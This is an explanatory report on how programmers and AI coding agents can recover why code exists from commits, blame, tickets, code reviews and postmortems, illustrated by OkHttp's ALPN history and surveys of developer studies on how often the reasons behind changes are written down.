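# Recovering why code exists from version control, tickets, reviews and postmortems

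## From a line of code to the reason for it

Programmers often have to change code that somebody else wrote years earlier, and they can rarely tell from the code alone why it was written that way. The reason may survive in a note attached to the change, a bug report, an argument between colleagues, or a team's account of a failure. Programmers have long searched these records for the reason behind a piece of code. AI agents, which use language models to read, edit and test code with little supervision, now have to do the same.

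Suppose such an agent is tidying OkHttp, a library that Android apps and other Java programs use to send web requests. In a file that Square (2016), the company behind the library, wrote for Android phones, the agent finds a line that looks up a class called `android.net.Network` but doesn't use the result. The method returns "true" on the next line. The agent is about to delete the lookup and the error handling around it, leaving only the "true". The method would still return the same answer on any phone with Android 5.0 or later, so a test on a recent phone would pass.

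The lookup is a version check. Android 5.0 introduced that class, so the lookup fails on older phones. Unless the phone has a separate Google security component, the method then returns "false" and OkHttp leaves Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN) switched off. ALPN is an extension of TLS, the encryption layer of HTTPS, that lets a client tell a server which protocols it supports. According to a comment above the method, ALPN is broken on Android 4.x. The code is roundabout because Android contained ALPN before it had a public interface for it, as a developer recounts in Public Object's *OkHttp + Restricted APIs* (2020). OkHttp therefore had to reach the feature by reflection, looking up classes and methods by name while the program runs.

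An agent that read the comment would presumably keep the line. But many odd lines have no comment, and the reason for them, if anyone wrote it down, is somewhere in the project's history.

### Chesterton's fence

Programmers have a proverb for this situation, taken from "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay about family life by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. The essay is in *The Thing*, which the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57* dates to 1929. Chesterton imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and proposes to remove it. A more intelligent reformer refuses: "I certainly won't let you clear it away. Go away and think." The first reformer may get permission to destroy it only once he can explain what it is for.

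Chesterton argues that fences do not grow and nobody builds them in their sleep, so someone had a reason for thinking this one would do somebody good. Until we know that reason, we cannot judge whether it was a good one. The rule is less conservative than its reputation, because it only requires reformers to learn why the fence was built before deciding what to do with it. They are then free to conclude that its purpose was bad from the start, has become bad since, or has lapsed.

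Code fits Chesterton's premise almost literally, since somebody put each line there on a date that the project has on file. Unlike someone removing the fence, a programmer removing code can look up the reason for it instead of only thinking about it. adamj.eu's *How to clean up unused code with Git* cites the fence when the programmer is fairly sure that a piece of code has no users but has not yet deleted it. It advises checking the history anyway, but acknowledges that this does not always produce a clear answer, a case Chesterton did not address.

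### What each record could hold

A version-control system, nearly always Git today, stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a commit message written by the author. A commit's diff is the set of lines it added and removed. Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

Projects keep other records alongside their commits. A ticket, or issue, is an entry in an issue tracker that reports a bug or requests a change. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project, with its own description and discussion. A code-review thread contains reviewers' comments on particular lines of the proposed change and the replies to them. A postmortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes people made afterwards.

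The searcher wants rationale, meaning the reasons for a change as distinct from a description of what changed. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scheme by Al Safwan and colleagues that divides rationale into fifteen parts. Three of them matter most here. The Goal is what the change was to achieve, the Need is why that was necessary, and the Alternatives are the other solutions that people considered but did not adopt. One example comes from Retrofit, another Java library. The Goal was to let programmers build a "success" response with a status code they choose. The Need was that tests could otherwise check only how a program handles the standard success code, 200.

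For somebody who is thinking of deleting code, the Need matters most. A Goal confirms that the code was deliberate, but only a Need tells the reader what would go wrong without it. The sources differ a good deal in how likely they are to contain one:

| Source | Who writes it, and when | For whom | Part of a reason it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Nobody; Git computes it on request | Anyone reading the file | None, only the commit to look up next |
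| Commit message | The author of the change, on saving it | Reviewers and later readers of the history | The Goal, and the Need if the author adds it |
| Ticket | A user or developer with a problem or a wish, usually before the change | Whoever might do the work | The Need, and Alternatives that come up in discussion |
| Code-review thread | Reviewers and the author, before the merge | Each other | Alternatives, and reasons for individual lines |
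| Postmortem | The people who dealt with a failure, afterwards | Colleagues who want to prevent a repeat | The Need, as the harm that a change is there to prevent |

Timing explains some of the gaps. People who write a ticket know the problem but not which lines will eventually fix it. Developers writing a commit message know the lines, but they have usually been working on the problem for days, so the Need can seem too obvious to mention. Reasons also appear outside the five sources, in code comments and pull request descriptions, both of which Sun and colleagues examined. They left out chat logs and mailing lists, partly because not every project had them, although developers do argue about design there.

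### The search, step by step

The search starts at a line of code and works outwards. Bitcoin Core Academy's *Codebase archaeology*, a guide for people who work on the main Bitcoin software, describes a programmer who is planning a change that involves `m_addr_send_times_mutex`. A mutex is a lock that stops two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, from using the same data at once.

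A text search finds the lock's declaration on line 233 of its file. Running blame on that line returns a commit by John Newbery, dated 10 July 2020, whose message describes moving some data and logic from one part of the program to another. Newbery had carried the line over from a different file. Blame correctly identifies the last commit to change the line, but that commit contains nothing on why the lock exists.

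There are two common ways past such a commit. One, described on adamj.eu, is to run blame again on the version of the file just before it, and repeat this until the commit that introduced the line appears. The other, used in the Bitcoin guide, is `git log -S`, which lists the commits that added or removed a given piece of text. In the guide's example it finds three commits, and the earliest in the sequence created the lock. That commit is dated March 2021, eight months later than the two that build on it, probably because Newbery reworked the series before the merge and Git keeps the date on which an author first wrote a commit. Sorting by date would therefore have led a searcher to the wrong commit. Renamed files can also cut a search short. Bitcoin's developers renamed `src/main` to `src/validation` in 2016, and a plain history of the new file stops at that point unless the searcher tells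 Git to follow the rename.

The message of the commit that created the lock reads "Change addr send times fields to be guarded by new mutex", which is a Goal. To find the Need, the searcher has to go from Git to GitHub, which hosts the project, and paste in the commit's identifier. This leads to pull request 21186, with its description, discussion and review threads. The pull request links to ticket 19398, which, according to the guide, contains the motivation for moving the data. The ticket explains the move, but the programmer was asking the narrower question of why those fields needed their own lock. The most promising place to look for that answer is the review thread on the commit that added the lock.

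Links between these records run in both directions, and a search in only one direction will miss some. To collect their material, Sun and colleagues looked for ticket and pull-request numbers in each commit message, then searched GitHub for discussions that mentioned the commit's identifier, then followed references from one discussion to another. The second and third steps can find relevant discussions even when the commit message contains no number. They also bring in discussions mainly about other changes, which two of the researchers had to remove by hand.

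The postmortem comes last because the code seldom links to it directly. A searcher who learns from a ticket that a change followed an outage can look for the postmortem by date or by the name of the failed component. Companies tend to keep postmortems in internal systems, so an outsider, or an agent with access only to the code repository, may get no further than the ticket.

### How OkHttp dropped ALPN

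Sun and colleagues use an earlier episode behind the version check in OkHttp to show how a reason can be scattered across several records. A commit with the message "Dropping ALPN support" removed the code that supported ALPN from `Platform.java`. The diff shows the same thing in more detail. Someone who had only the message and the diff would know what the author did but not why.

The Need was in three other places. One was a comment at the head of the class that described Android 4.4 as having a "concurrency bug", a fault that appears only when several threads run at once. The other two were tickets 666 and 647, which contained the details. A function that OkHttp called to set up ALPN was not thread-safe, and this caused a segmentation fault, an illegal use of memory that crashes the whole app, inside Android's encryption library. Only ticket 666 contained the Alternatives, small workarounds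 in the code that developers had discussed as possible stopgaps until a repaired Android reached enough phones.

Sun and colleagues stress that no single record contained Goal, Need and Alternatives together. One source they did not examine, Square's *OkHttp 1.x Change Log*, comes fairly close. The change log, which the developers write for users of the library, lists ALPN for Android 4.4 as new in version 1.5.0, on 7 March 2014. The entry for version 1.5.4, on 14 April, announces the feature's removal and adds that every version of Android then shipping had a concurrency bug. This release note therefore contains both the Goal and the Need, while the commit message had only the Goal.

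This commit is also awkward for blame because blame covers only the lines still in a file, and here the author removed lines. A developer who wondered why OkHttp did not use ALPN on Android 4.4, and thought of adding it, would have had only the class comment to start from. ALPN did come back at some point, because Square's *OkHttp 2.x Change Log* records that the team disabled it on Android 4.4 again in March 2015, this time because of crashes in "the underlying OpenSSL code". In a later version of the file, which still bears the copyright line of Square (2012), a remark that the Android 4.4 implementation "was unstable" has replaced the comment's description of the concurrency bug.

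### Written, reachable, true, still in force

A search like this one can fail because nobody wrote the reason down, the trail of records doesn't lead to it, the recorded reason is false, or it no longer holds. Each possibility calls for a different kind of evidence.

In the ALPN case, developers had written down plenty, and a patient searcher could find it. When a search finds nothing, the searcher usually cannot tell which of the first two conditions failed. An agent that followed links would have ended up in the same position whether ticket 666 had never existed or had existed with no link to the commit. This report calls that position "missing history", meaning that a search of the records found no reason for a structure. A reason may still have existed.

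It is harder to check that a recorded reason is true than that it exists. Few cents about my commits' *fix #557* (2021) describes a crash much like OkHttp's, in which thirty threads opening secure connections to Google at once could bring down a program that relied on code from Android 4.4. The developer applied Android's own fix for the ALPN fault, which people had discussed widely on OkHttp's tracker, but the crash continued. A second fix, recommended in comments from Google's side, did not help either. The crash occurred because simultaneous connections to one site shared a session, so two of them could free the same memory. Adding the missing part of a 2010 security fix solved the problem. This does not refute tickets 666 and 647, since the Android engineers who wrote the first fix also considered the ALPN call unsafe. But the old library evidently had more than one fault with nearly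 the same symptom, so the ticket's diagnosis does not explain every such crash.

A reason for code is still live if removing the code would do harm. Square's *OkHttp 3.x Change Log* records that version 3.13.0 began to require Android 5 or later on 4 February 2019, which ended the reason for keeping ALPN off on Android 4.4. The developers made the change because they wanted phones with built-in support for TLS 1.2, which Google had added in Android 5.0, according to Cash App's *OkHttp 3.13 Requires Android 5+*. The decision had nothing to do with ALPN. The text of a 2014 ticket would not show that its subject had lapsed in this way, so the reader has to compare the ticket with what the project supports today.

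The team knew all this and deleted the code for Android 4.4 as obsolete. Version 3.13.1 came out the next day. Apps that supplied their own versions of two security classes had begun to crash, because some of the deleted code had also supported them.

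## What developers say about searching for reasons

The OkHttp developers missed something about code that their own team maintained, so outsiders are unlikely to do better. To learn how searches for the reasons behind code usually go, researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers, and a few have sat beside them at work. In the surveys, most developers say they usually find the reason they want. Researchers who closely followed individual searches and bugs came to much more pessimistic conclusions.

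### The parts of a reason

The fifteen-part scheme mentioned earlier comes from Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022), in *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*. They interviewed 20 developers and ran two surveys, each with 26 usable responses. Each interviewee first described a real occasion on which they had investigated a commit, then broke "rationale" down into parts. The researchers then showed them a list of nine parts from earlier research, which they could extend or cut. Interviewees proposed 18 additions, many of them overlapping, and the researchers merged the full list into fifteen parts in four groups.

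| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Objective | Goal (what the developer wanted to achieve), Need (why that was necessary), Benefits (what good it would do) |
| Design | Constraints (what limited the choice of solution), Alternatives (which other solutions there were), Selected alternative (why the developer chose this one), Dependency (which other changes this one relies on) |
| Execution | Committer (who made the change), Time (why it happened then), Location (which files or classes changed), Modifications (what changed in them), Explanation of modifications (how the new code works) |
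| Evaluation | Validation (how the change achieves the goal), Maturity stage (how finished the code is), Side effects (what else the change affects) |

Hardly any developers want all fifteen components at once. A component stayed on the list even if some interviewees had struck it out. Three struck out Alternatives, and one of them objected that developers don't actually implement alternatives.

Al Safwan and Servant's *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (2019), an earlier paper based on the same interviews, illustrates the components with an imaginary commit that sorts a list of products by price. A user had asked for this, which is the Need. The program had to run on small devices with little memory, which is a Constraint. Bucket sort was an Alternative, but the developer would have needed to know the highest price in advance. The developer selected heap sort because it uses little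 memory and its speed is predictable. A later programmer who knew only the Goal might well replace heap sort with a routine that is faster on a desktop computer but runs out of memory on the small devices.

### Finding reasons, recording them and giving up

Al Safwan and colleagues also asked the interviewees and the respondents to their first survey, 46 people in all, about searching for the reasons behind commits. Of the 46, 56% search at least several times a week, and only 11%, about five people, rarely or almost never find the reason. A usual search takes less than ten minutes for 55% of them, but 46% spend more than half an hour on hard cases. Most (71%) said they often or almost always record the rationale for their own commits.

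The answers were less encouraging when the researchers asked about each component separately. Developers most easily find the committer, the location and the modifications, which a version-control system stores automatically. The Goal and the time come next, and after that the success rate drops quickly. Side effects and alternatives are the hardest to find, followed by constraints. Al Safwan's dissertation, *Toward Better Understanding and Documentation of Rationale for Code Changes* (2023), lists the same three as components that developers need, struggle to find and rarely write down. The Need, one of the six components that developers want most, ranks somewhere in the middle, below the Goal.

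Developers seldom record the constraints on code, its side effects or its maturity stage, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete it. Knowing the constraints and side effects would help them foresee harm, and knowing the maturity stage would help them tell whether a strange line was a temporary hack.

The researchers asked the interviewees and the 26 respondents to the second survey an open question about why they abandon a search, and drew 69 points from the answers. The most common causes were the state of the code, such as a commit too large to follow (20% of the points), missing or vague documentation (19%), effort (17%), and changes of personnel (12%). Participants also blamed gaps in their own knowledge (9%), emotions such as frustration (4%), and deadlines or the team's productivity (about 7% together). In the other 12%, participants named no cause, and half of these points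 came from people who said they never give up for good. One said they would interrupt a colleague after half an hour instead. Another would stop after an hour and make a best guess.

One participant could not see why some code checked an input redundantly, gave up looking for the reason, and later removed the check because the code made more sense without it. It is unknown whether this broke anything. Like the first reformer in Chesterton's story of the fence, this developer removed something without knowing why it was there, but only after looking for a reason.

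### How developers read history

In *Software History under the Lens* (2015), Codoban, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues studied why and how developers read version history. They interviewed 14 developers from 11 companies, with an average of 13 years of experience, and then surveyed 217 people through Reddit and Twitter. Developers read commits from the past two weeks or so mainly to keep up with their colleagues. They read older commits to recover lost knowledge, including why a piece of code is the way it is.

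Interviewees described three steps in finding a particular commit. They first narrow the search, perhaps to the commits that changed one snippet or to those made between a working version and a broken one. Then they skim the remaining commits, and finally they try to understand the few that look promising. Commit messages and diffs are good enough for skimming, but interviewees had the most success finding the deeper reasons when they asked the commit's author or another colleague who knew the code.

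In the survey, commit messages were the most popular way to understand a commit and also the most common source of complaint. Of the respondents, 66% had trouble with uninformative messages, 54% with tangled commits, which mix changes made for different purposes, and 47% with too much information. Following code through earlier versions was difficult for 31%, often because somebody had moved it. One interviewee traced a line to version 721, found that this commit had only moved it, and eventually reached its origin in version 507. Another had to look for old versions in backup files.

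Some teams find reasons more easily. One interviewee praised colleagues for writing messages so explicit that the team could look up a puzzling line and see what its author had intended.

### Watching developers search

Survey answers depend on what people remember. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) instead watched 17 Microsoft developers at work, noted what they did minute by minute, and sorted the information they sought into 21 types. One type was why code was implemented in a particular way.

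The counts appear in the slides of *The Next IDE* (2010), a talk by Venolia, one of the three researchers. Developers searched for the reason behind an implementation 18 times. They got an answer five times, put the search off seven times and gave up once. The other five searches were still going when the observer left. Venolia counts eight of the 18 searches (44%) as unsuccessful. Without those five, the rate would be eight out of 13 (62%). But the developers meant to return to the seven searches they had put off, and some probably had their answer by the next day, so the figure is best read as the share of searches that held up someone's work. The sample is also small, since only six of the 17 developers asked the question while an observer was present.

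These developers searched the change history and bug reports, and asked whoever had written the code. Ko and colleagues concluded that in most cases design knowledge existed only in coworkers' minds. One developer said that after long meetings ended in agreement, nobody wrote the reasons for the decision into the specification. Asking coworkers was sometimes hard because developers struggled to describe a complicated situation in a running program. Fifteen of the 17 developers deferred at least one decision because they lacked knowledge about the design.

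In one survey of Microsoft developers reported in *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006), 66% said understanding the rationale behind code was a serious problem for them, the highest share for any of the 19 problems listed. Eighty-two percent said it takes a lot of effort to learn why code is implemented the way it is, and 73% said the same of learning whether it was a temporary workaround. On average, developers spent 42% of their time for understanding code on reading the source and 16% on the comments and diffs of past changes. When the code didn't answer their question, they went to ask a colleague.

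Interviewees who found an answer rarely wrote it down, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Adding a comment meant editing the file and submitting the change, possibly with a review and a full run of the tests. Some also thought what they had learned was not authoritative enough, or feared that a comment under their name would make them the expert on that code.

For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers (2010) asked 179 Microsoft developers which questions about code they had recently found hard to answer. Questions about rationale formed the largest of 21 categories, with 42 reports. Fifteen developers had wondered why something had not been done another way, and nine had wondered whether a piece of code was intentional, accidental or a hack. LaToza and Myers caution that these counts do not measure how often a question comes up, since people report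 what they remember.

### Ten bugs and the people who fixed them

Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, compared the records of ten bugs at Microsoft with what had actually happened, which none of the studies above did. They chose nine at random from three product divisions, all closed within the previous two weeks so that memories were fresh. The tenth came from customer support because they wanted a bug that a customer had reported. For each bug, they collected the electronic records, then worked backwards from the last person who had touched it to the people and documents that person mentioned. They interviewed 26 people in all.

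The bug records (tickets, in this report's terms) were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. One record classed a faulty test as faulty code. Another gave the outcome as "Won't Fix" when the program was behaving as designed. Two had no link to the code that fixed the bug, and three did not describe the fix. In four cases the official owner had no part or stake in solving the problem.

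The researchers kept four histories of every bug, each building on the one before, to see how much each kind of evidence contributed. The last column totals the events they logged for all ten bugs.

| Level | Evidence | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fields and change log of the bug record, collected automatically | 103 |
| 2 | Emails and other electronic records as well, matched automatically | 315 |
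| 3 | The same material after a person had read it closely and followed up hints | 519 |
| 4 | Interviews with the people involved | 617 |

The automatic history from the bug record contained about a sixth of the events in the final history. At the third level, a person might notice a remark that another group's concerns would go into a separate bug, work out who belonged to that group, and search for that bug's record even though no number was given. Such reading recovered most of the events. Excluding the three largest bugs, it produced 113, compared with 118 after the interviews.

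The interviews changed the stories more than these totals suggest. In one case, a close reading pointed to 15 people, and the interviews reduced this to nine. In another, a developer had committed hundreds of new lines shortly after somebody found the bug. The interviews showed that he had copied them from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought. Blame would have correctly shown who committed the lines and when, but any record of the original reasons for them would have been in the old company's files. Aranda and Venolia judged that the electronic history omitted important details in nine of the ten cases, even with every email, specification and meeting request they could find.

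Questions beginning with "why" were probably the hardest to answer without interviews, such as why a group decided not to fix a certain bug, or why a tester reported a failure that she suspected was a false alarm. People had settled many such matters face to face without taking notes. The group that declined to fix the bug was meeting daily to get through a backlog and gave most bugs a minute or less. Other decisions depended on which team was responsible for a piece of code, and people may prefer not to argue about that in a permanent record.

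Most of these questions concern how people behaved, because Aranda and Venolia were studying coordination between colleagues. They did not test whether a programmer could learn the purpose of a given line. The decision not to fix a bug is similar to a line's purpose, though, since it explains why the code still does something a user reported as wrong.

Their follow-up survey is more relevant to the programmer's problem. They wrote to 1,500 Microsoft employees and received 110 responses, each about the last bug the respondent had helped to close. In 70% of cases the fix involved committing code, and 23% of those bug records had no link to the code, a gap that other researchers have measured across whole projects. The root cause was incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 26% of cases, as was the description of the corrective action in 35%. These figures are rough because the response rate was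 7.3%, and the respondents were judging records of their own work.

### Why the surveys look better than the field study

Aranda and Venolia found no complete record among ten, which seems strange if 71% of developers regularly record their reasons. Part of the explanation is that developers can ask colleagues. Al Safwan and colleagues asked how often people find the rationale but not where, and they acknowledge that some of it may have come from teammates because nobody had documented it. One participant said the length of a hard search "depends how responsive the other person is." Three others said they would give up when the documentation and the author were both unavailable. A developer who finds nothing in the ticket but gets an explanation from a colleague has found the reason, but the ticket still doesn't contain it.

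Developers also tend to flatter themselves in self-reports. The 71% were describing their own habits, whereas the 66% who complained to Codoban and colleagues about uninformative messages were mostly describing other people's. The figures come from different samples, so they don't strictly conflict, but the two groups probably meant different things by a recorded reason. Many of the participants who said they usually record the rationale were probably thinking of the Goal, since they also said they rarely record alternatives or constraints.

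Two studies give more direct evidence that developers misjudge their own records. LaToza and colleagues heard in interviews that teams almost never keep design documents up to date, but their survey respondents said that teams keep 51% of them current, and the researchers could not reconcile the two. In Aranda and Venolia's survey, nobody counted more than 15 people as directly involved in their bug, yet three of the ten bugs the researchers investigated had involved 21 or more. Apparently even people who had played a main part in fixing a bug did not know how many others had worked on it.

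The field study also applied a stricter test than a developer would. Aranda and Venolia counted a record as incomplete if it lacked anything important in the bug's history, whereas a developer can stop searching after learning enough to carry on. A ticket could fail their test and still contain the one sentence that a programmer needs. For somebody who only wants to know what a fix was for, the 26% figure for deficient root causes is probably a better guide than the ten incomplete records out of ten, although it may make the records look better than they are. Researchers who label commits by hand avoid the problem of self-reports by counting what the messages contain.

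### Searching without anyone to ask

An agent that can read the repository and tickets but cannot question anyone will probably fail more often than the 11% figure suggests. It is unclear how much more often, because the surveys did not separate reasons developers read from reasons they heard from colleagues.

Some obstacles that stop people would affect an agent less. It can read a very large commit in seconds, doesn't get frustrated, and has no reason to stop after half an hour. In 2009, Aranda and Venolia considered software much worse than people at connecting scattered evidence. Current language models can do much of this work, which would put an agent nearer to their third level than to the first. But the researchers reached the third level with access to internal emails, meeting requests and specifications, and a coding agent often has none of these. If the developer left the company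 without writing the reason down, an agent can't recover it by reading faster.

The agent is likely to find some kinds of reasons more often than others. If it finds the Goal of a commit but no mention of a constraint, that is weak evidence that there was no constraint, since developers seldom record constraints even when they record the Goal. The agent should also check a ticket's stated root cause against the diff and the tests before relying on it. If it can ask the author a question, Codoban and colleagues' interviews suggest that this is worth trying before searching the log again.

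All these numbers are old, and many come from one company. The 2006, 2007 and 2009 studies took place at Microsoft and share an author, Gina Venolia. The 179 developers in the 2010 study also worked there. At the time of the 2006 study, most Microsoft developers had private offices near their teammates, so they could easily ask each other questions and had little reason to write things down. Remote teams may write more down, but none of these studies tested that. The survey by Codoban and colleagues covered a wider range of employers, but it dates from 2015 and relied on volunteers from social media. Al Safwan and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, online communities and participants' own contacts, and conducted their interviews before the first paper appeared in August 2019.

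Aranda and Venolia thought their main finding would hold at other large companies, which seemed to use bug records in a similar way. They were less sure about open-source projects, where contributors may never meet and most discussion happens in writing, and they left that question for others to test.

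## How often the reason was written down

Much of the debate in open-source projects happens in public records, so researchers can count the recorded reasons instead of relying on developers' memories. Their estimates of the share of commit messages that give a reason range from 16% to 99%, mainly because they define "reason" differently. Under a common definition, the results for ordinary open-source projects are fairly consistent. The Goal of a change is almost always recorded, while the Need is recorded for about half of all changes, usually outside the commit message.

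### Commit messages in five Java projects

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied five popular Java projects: Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, JUnit4, OkHttp and Retrofit. They collected every commit up to February 2021, removed those with automatically generated messages, and randomly sampled 1,649 of the remaining 29,348. They dropped 52 tangled commits from the sample. Two of the researchers read the other 1,597 messages and independently noted whether each had a "what", which summarises the change, and a "why", which gives a reason for it.

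On average, 56% of the messages included both what changed and why, 28% included only what changed, and 12% included only why. Another 65 messages (4%), such as "Polish" and "minor changes in test", included neither. The share with both ranged from 42% to 82% by project. In total, about 68% of the messages included a reason.

The two readers rarely disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also asked 30 experienced contributors to label four messages each, and 102 of those 120 labels matched the researchers' own. But high agreement shows only that people can apply the rules consistently, and two of these rules were generous.

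A message counted as having a why even if it only linked to a ticket or pull request, or if its reason was too obvious to need writing down, as in "fix typo a->an". To study how developers phrase their reasons, the researchers drew a second sample of 271 messages with both a what and a why. Of these, 19 gave only a link as the reason and 49 gave no reason at all. The other 203 (75%) gave a reason in words, which works out at 42% of all messages. Messages with only a why could add up to 12 percentage points, depending on how many are bare links, so between 42% and 54% of all messages contain a reason in words.

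Most of the 49 obvious cases are harmless, because nobody will later wonder about a corrected typo or a new version number. Leaving such changes out of the total would raise the range to 47–60%. But 15 of the 49 were refactorings and clean-ups, and Tian and colleagues' example includes the words "drop JDK 8 support". A programmer who later wondered why the project stopped supporting JDK 8, an old version of the Java development kit, would not find out from this message.

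A message can give a reason without stating the Need. Of the 252 messages, 116 described a problem with the existing code or a requirement behind the change, which is close to the Need. Others mentioned a benefit, a convention or a connection with an earlier commit. By the same arithmetic, about 24% of all messages described a problem or a requirement.

Nearly half of the bug-fix messages in the second sample described the fault, compared with 13% for new features and adaptations and 7% for clean-ups and similar improvements. In one bug-fix message, the developer explained that unexpected character sets caused errors that a misbehaving web server could use to crash the client. Anyone who later thinks the extra error handling is pointless can learn from this message what it prevents. Odd-looking code probably comes from bug fixes more often than from clean-ups, so the average for all messages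 may slightly understate how often the reason for such code was written down.

### When the only reason is a link

Tian and colleagues knew that their rule on links was controversial. Some developers consider a link a convenient way to give the full details, while others object that readers lose the reason if the link stops working. The choice matters because links are common. Faragó, Färber and Petrov (2023), in *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning*, estimate that about 40% of messages link to a ticket or pull request.

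Faragó and colleagues do not accept a link as a reason. One of their examples is the message "Fix Sass + CSS Modules (#3186)". A reader can gather from it that two tools for styling web pages did not work together, but cannot tell what had gone wrong. Faragó and colleagues also criticise Tian and colleagues for accepting the word "fix" as a reason, although the earlier paper describes no such rule.

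The link is still useful to somebody who can open ticket 3186, but it shouldn't count as a reason in both the message and the ticket. The ticket may not contain a reason at all. In *Commit Message Matters*, Li and Ahmed (2023) found several problems that could keep such links from supplying the reason. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, on the contents of the links as well as the messages. It beat earlier classifiers by 12% on F1, a score that combines the share of a program's finds that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Evidently, some messages that pass only because they include a link should fail.

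Links can also stop working. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023), in *18 million links in commit messages*, collected links from 23,110 GitHub projects and found that dead ones were frequent. Of the links to pages that tend to change, 14% no longer worked. A ticket number is probably safer than a link to an outside website, unless the project has changed trackers.

### Reading every record of 63 changes

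Sun and colleagues read both the commit message and the other records attached to each change to label examples for Argus, a tool that extracts reasons automatically. They started with the 1,649 commits that Tian and colleagues had sampled, kept those that changed Java code, and removed the tangled and unusually large ones, which left 830. They then drew 63 at random, 12 or 13 from each project.

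Two of them labelled the 2,602 sentences in the 291 relevant records. They looked for nine of the fifteen components in Al Safwan and colleagues' scheme, leaving out those that Git stores automatically and the Benefits, which they could not reliably tell apart from the Need. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.58 at first and rose to 0.79 as they refined their written rules. Deciding which part of a reason a sentence expresses is evidently harder than deciding whether a message contains a reason.

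They found the Goal for 61 of the 63 commits, the Need for 34 and Alternatives for nine. For four commits, they found why the developers had preferred the chosen solution. Each remaining component appeared at most twice. Only one commit had no rationale. It added to-do notes to a JUnit4 file and had an empty message and no discussion.

Sixty of the commit messages contained the Goal, but only ten contained the Need. For eight of those ten, the Need was also in another record, and for 24 more commits it was only in other records. Reading all the records instead of just the messages would therefore have raised the share of commits with a known Need from 16% to 54%.

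| Record | Number read | With any rationale | Sentences with the Need | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message | 63 | 61 (97%) | 14 | Goal |
| Pull request (description and discussion) | 49 | 42 (86%) | 28 | Goal, Alternatives, selected alternative, validation, side effects |
| Ticket | 24 | 18 (75%) | 39 | Goal, Alternatives, selected alternative, maturity stage |
| Comment describing a method | 16 | 6 (38%) | 3 | Goal |
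| Code-review thread | 14 | 2 (14%) | 0 | Alternatives, selected alternative, side effects |
| Comment describing a class | 57 | 3 (5%) | 1 | Goal |
| Other code comments | 68 | 3 (4%) | 1 | Goal |

The 24 tickets contained almost half of all sentences expressing a Need. Tickets also take the longest to read. Those with any rationale averaged 36 sentences, and only about a fifth of those explained the change. Commit messages with rationale averaged fewer than two sentences, nearly all of them relevant. The main drawback of tickets is that most changes don't have one. Sun and colleagues' averages imply that about 21 of the 63 commits had a relevant ticket and about 43 had a pull request.

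Twelve of the 14 code-review threads contained no rationale. The other two contained rejected solutions and the reasons for rejecting them, but no Need. A thread is therefore still worth reading before replacing a strange structure with a more obvious one, though the sample is too small to show how often that would help.

The low figures for code comments need careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues asked whether a comment explained a particular change, but most comments describe what the code does now. A comment could therefore fail their test and still explain a strange line. They also read only the comments in the classes and methods that the commit modified.

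They found the Need for six or seven commits in every project, although a sample of about a dozen commits per project could easily miss real differences. The projects did differ in the kind of record they used. The 12 commits from Spring Boot had seven tickets and only three pull requests, while the 13 from Retrofit had four tickets and 11 pull requests. A searcher can check which kind of record a team prefers before investigating any particular line of code.

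The earlier study found a reason in 68% of commit messages, while Sun and colleagues found a Need in 16%. Most of the gap comes from the definition. Sun and colleagues counted a description of a problem as a Need only if it also conveyed why the developer made the change. If a Goal is enough, 97% of their messages contained rationale. Differences between projects can't explain the gap, because both studies used the same projects and Sun and colleagues drew their commits from the earlier sample.

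### Constraints were missing altogether

Sun and colleagues found no sentences that expressed a constraint on the choice of solution. This is their most worrying result for anyone investigating odd code. Code often looks odd because the developer could not use the obvious solution, perhaps because the program had to run on old phones or a third-party library had a bug.

Finding none in 63 commits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. It also fits with developers telling Al Safwan and colleagues that they seldom write constraints down. A limit the whole team knows about hardly seems worth mentioning once the code works.

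Some constraints may have been labelled as something else. In the OkHttp case, Sun and colleagues treated the concurrency bug in Android 4.4 as part of the explanation for why the developers removed ALPN, but the bug also limited what OkHttp could do on those phones. The scheme's components overlap by design, so a labeller could reasonably have put the bug in either category. A search for constraints should therefore include descriptions of failures in other people's software as well as explicit statements that a solution was impossible.

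Commits with these hidden constraints would already be among the 34 with a Need. The records for the other 29 contained neither a Need nor a constraint, though some of those changes probably had constraints that nobody wrote down.

### Linux and the 99% figure

The highest rate comes from a single file in the Linux kernel, the one containing the out-of-memory killer. This component kills a running program when the computer runs out of memory, so that the system doesn't crash. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) labelled the messages of 366 commits made to this file between 2005 and 2022, and found that 98.9% had at least one sentence of rationale.

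Some of these messages give the reason a searcher would be looking for. One commit gave the out-of-memory killer its own limit on how often it may write to the kernel's log. The kernel already had a shared limit, so the second one looks redundant. But according to the message, the out-of-memory killer should still be able to report when another part of the kernel floods the log. A programmer about to merge the two limits would learn from this message what could go wrong.

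Dhaouadi and colleagues also counted many other messages that said much less. They accepted a single word such as "fix" or "cleanup" as rationale, because it implies a judgement about the old code, and they accepted the sentence "Unify it." This kind of rationale is closer to a Goal than to a Need. By that standard the five Java projects do nearly as well, with rationale in 97% of the messages that Sun and colleagues read.

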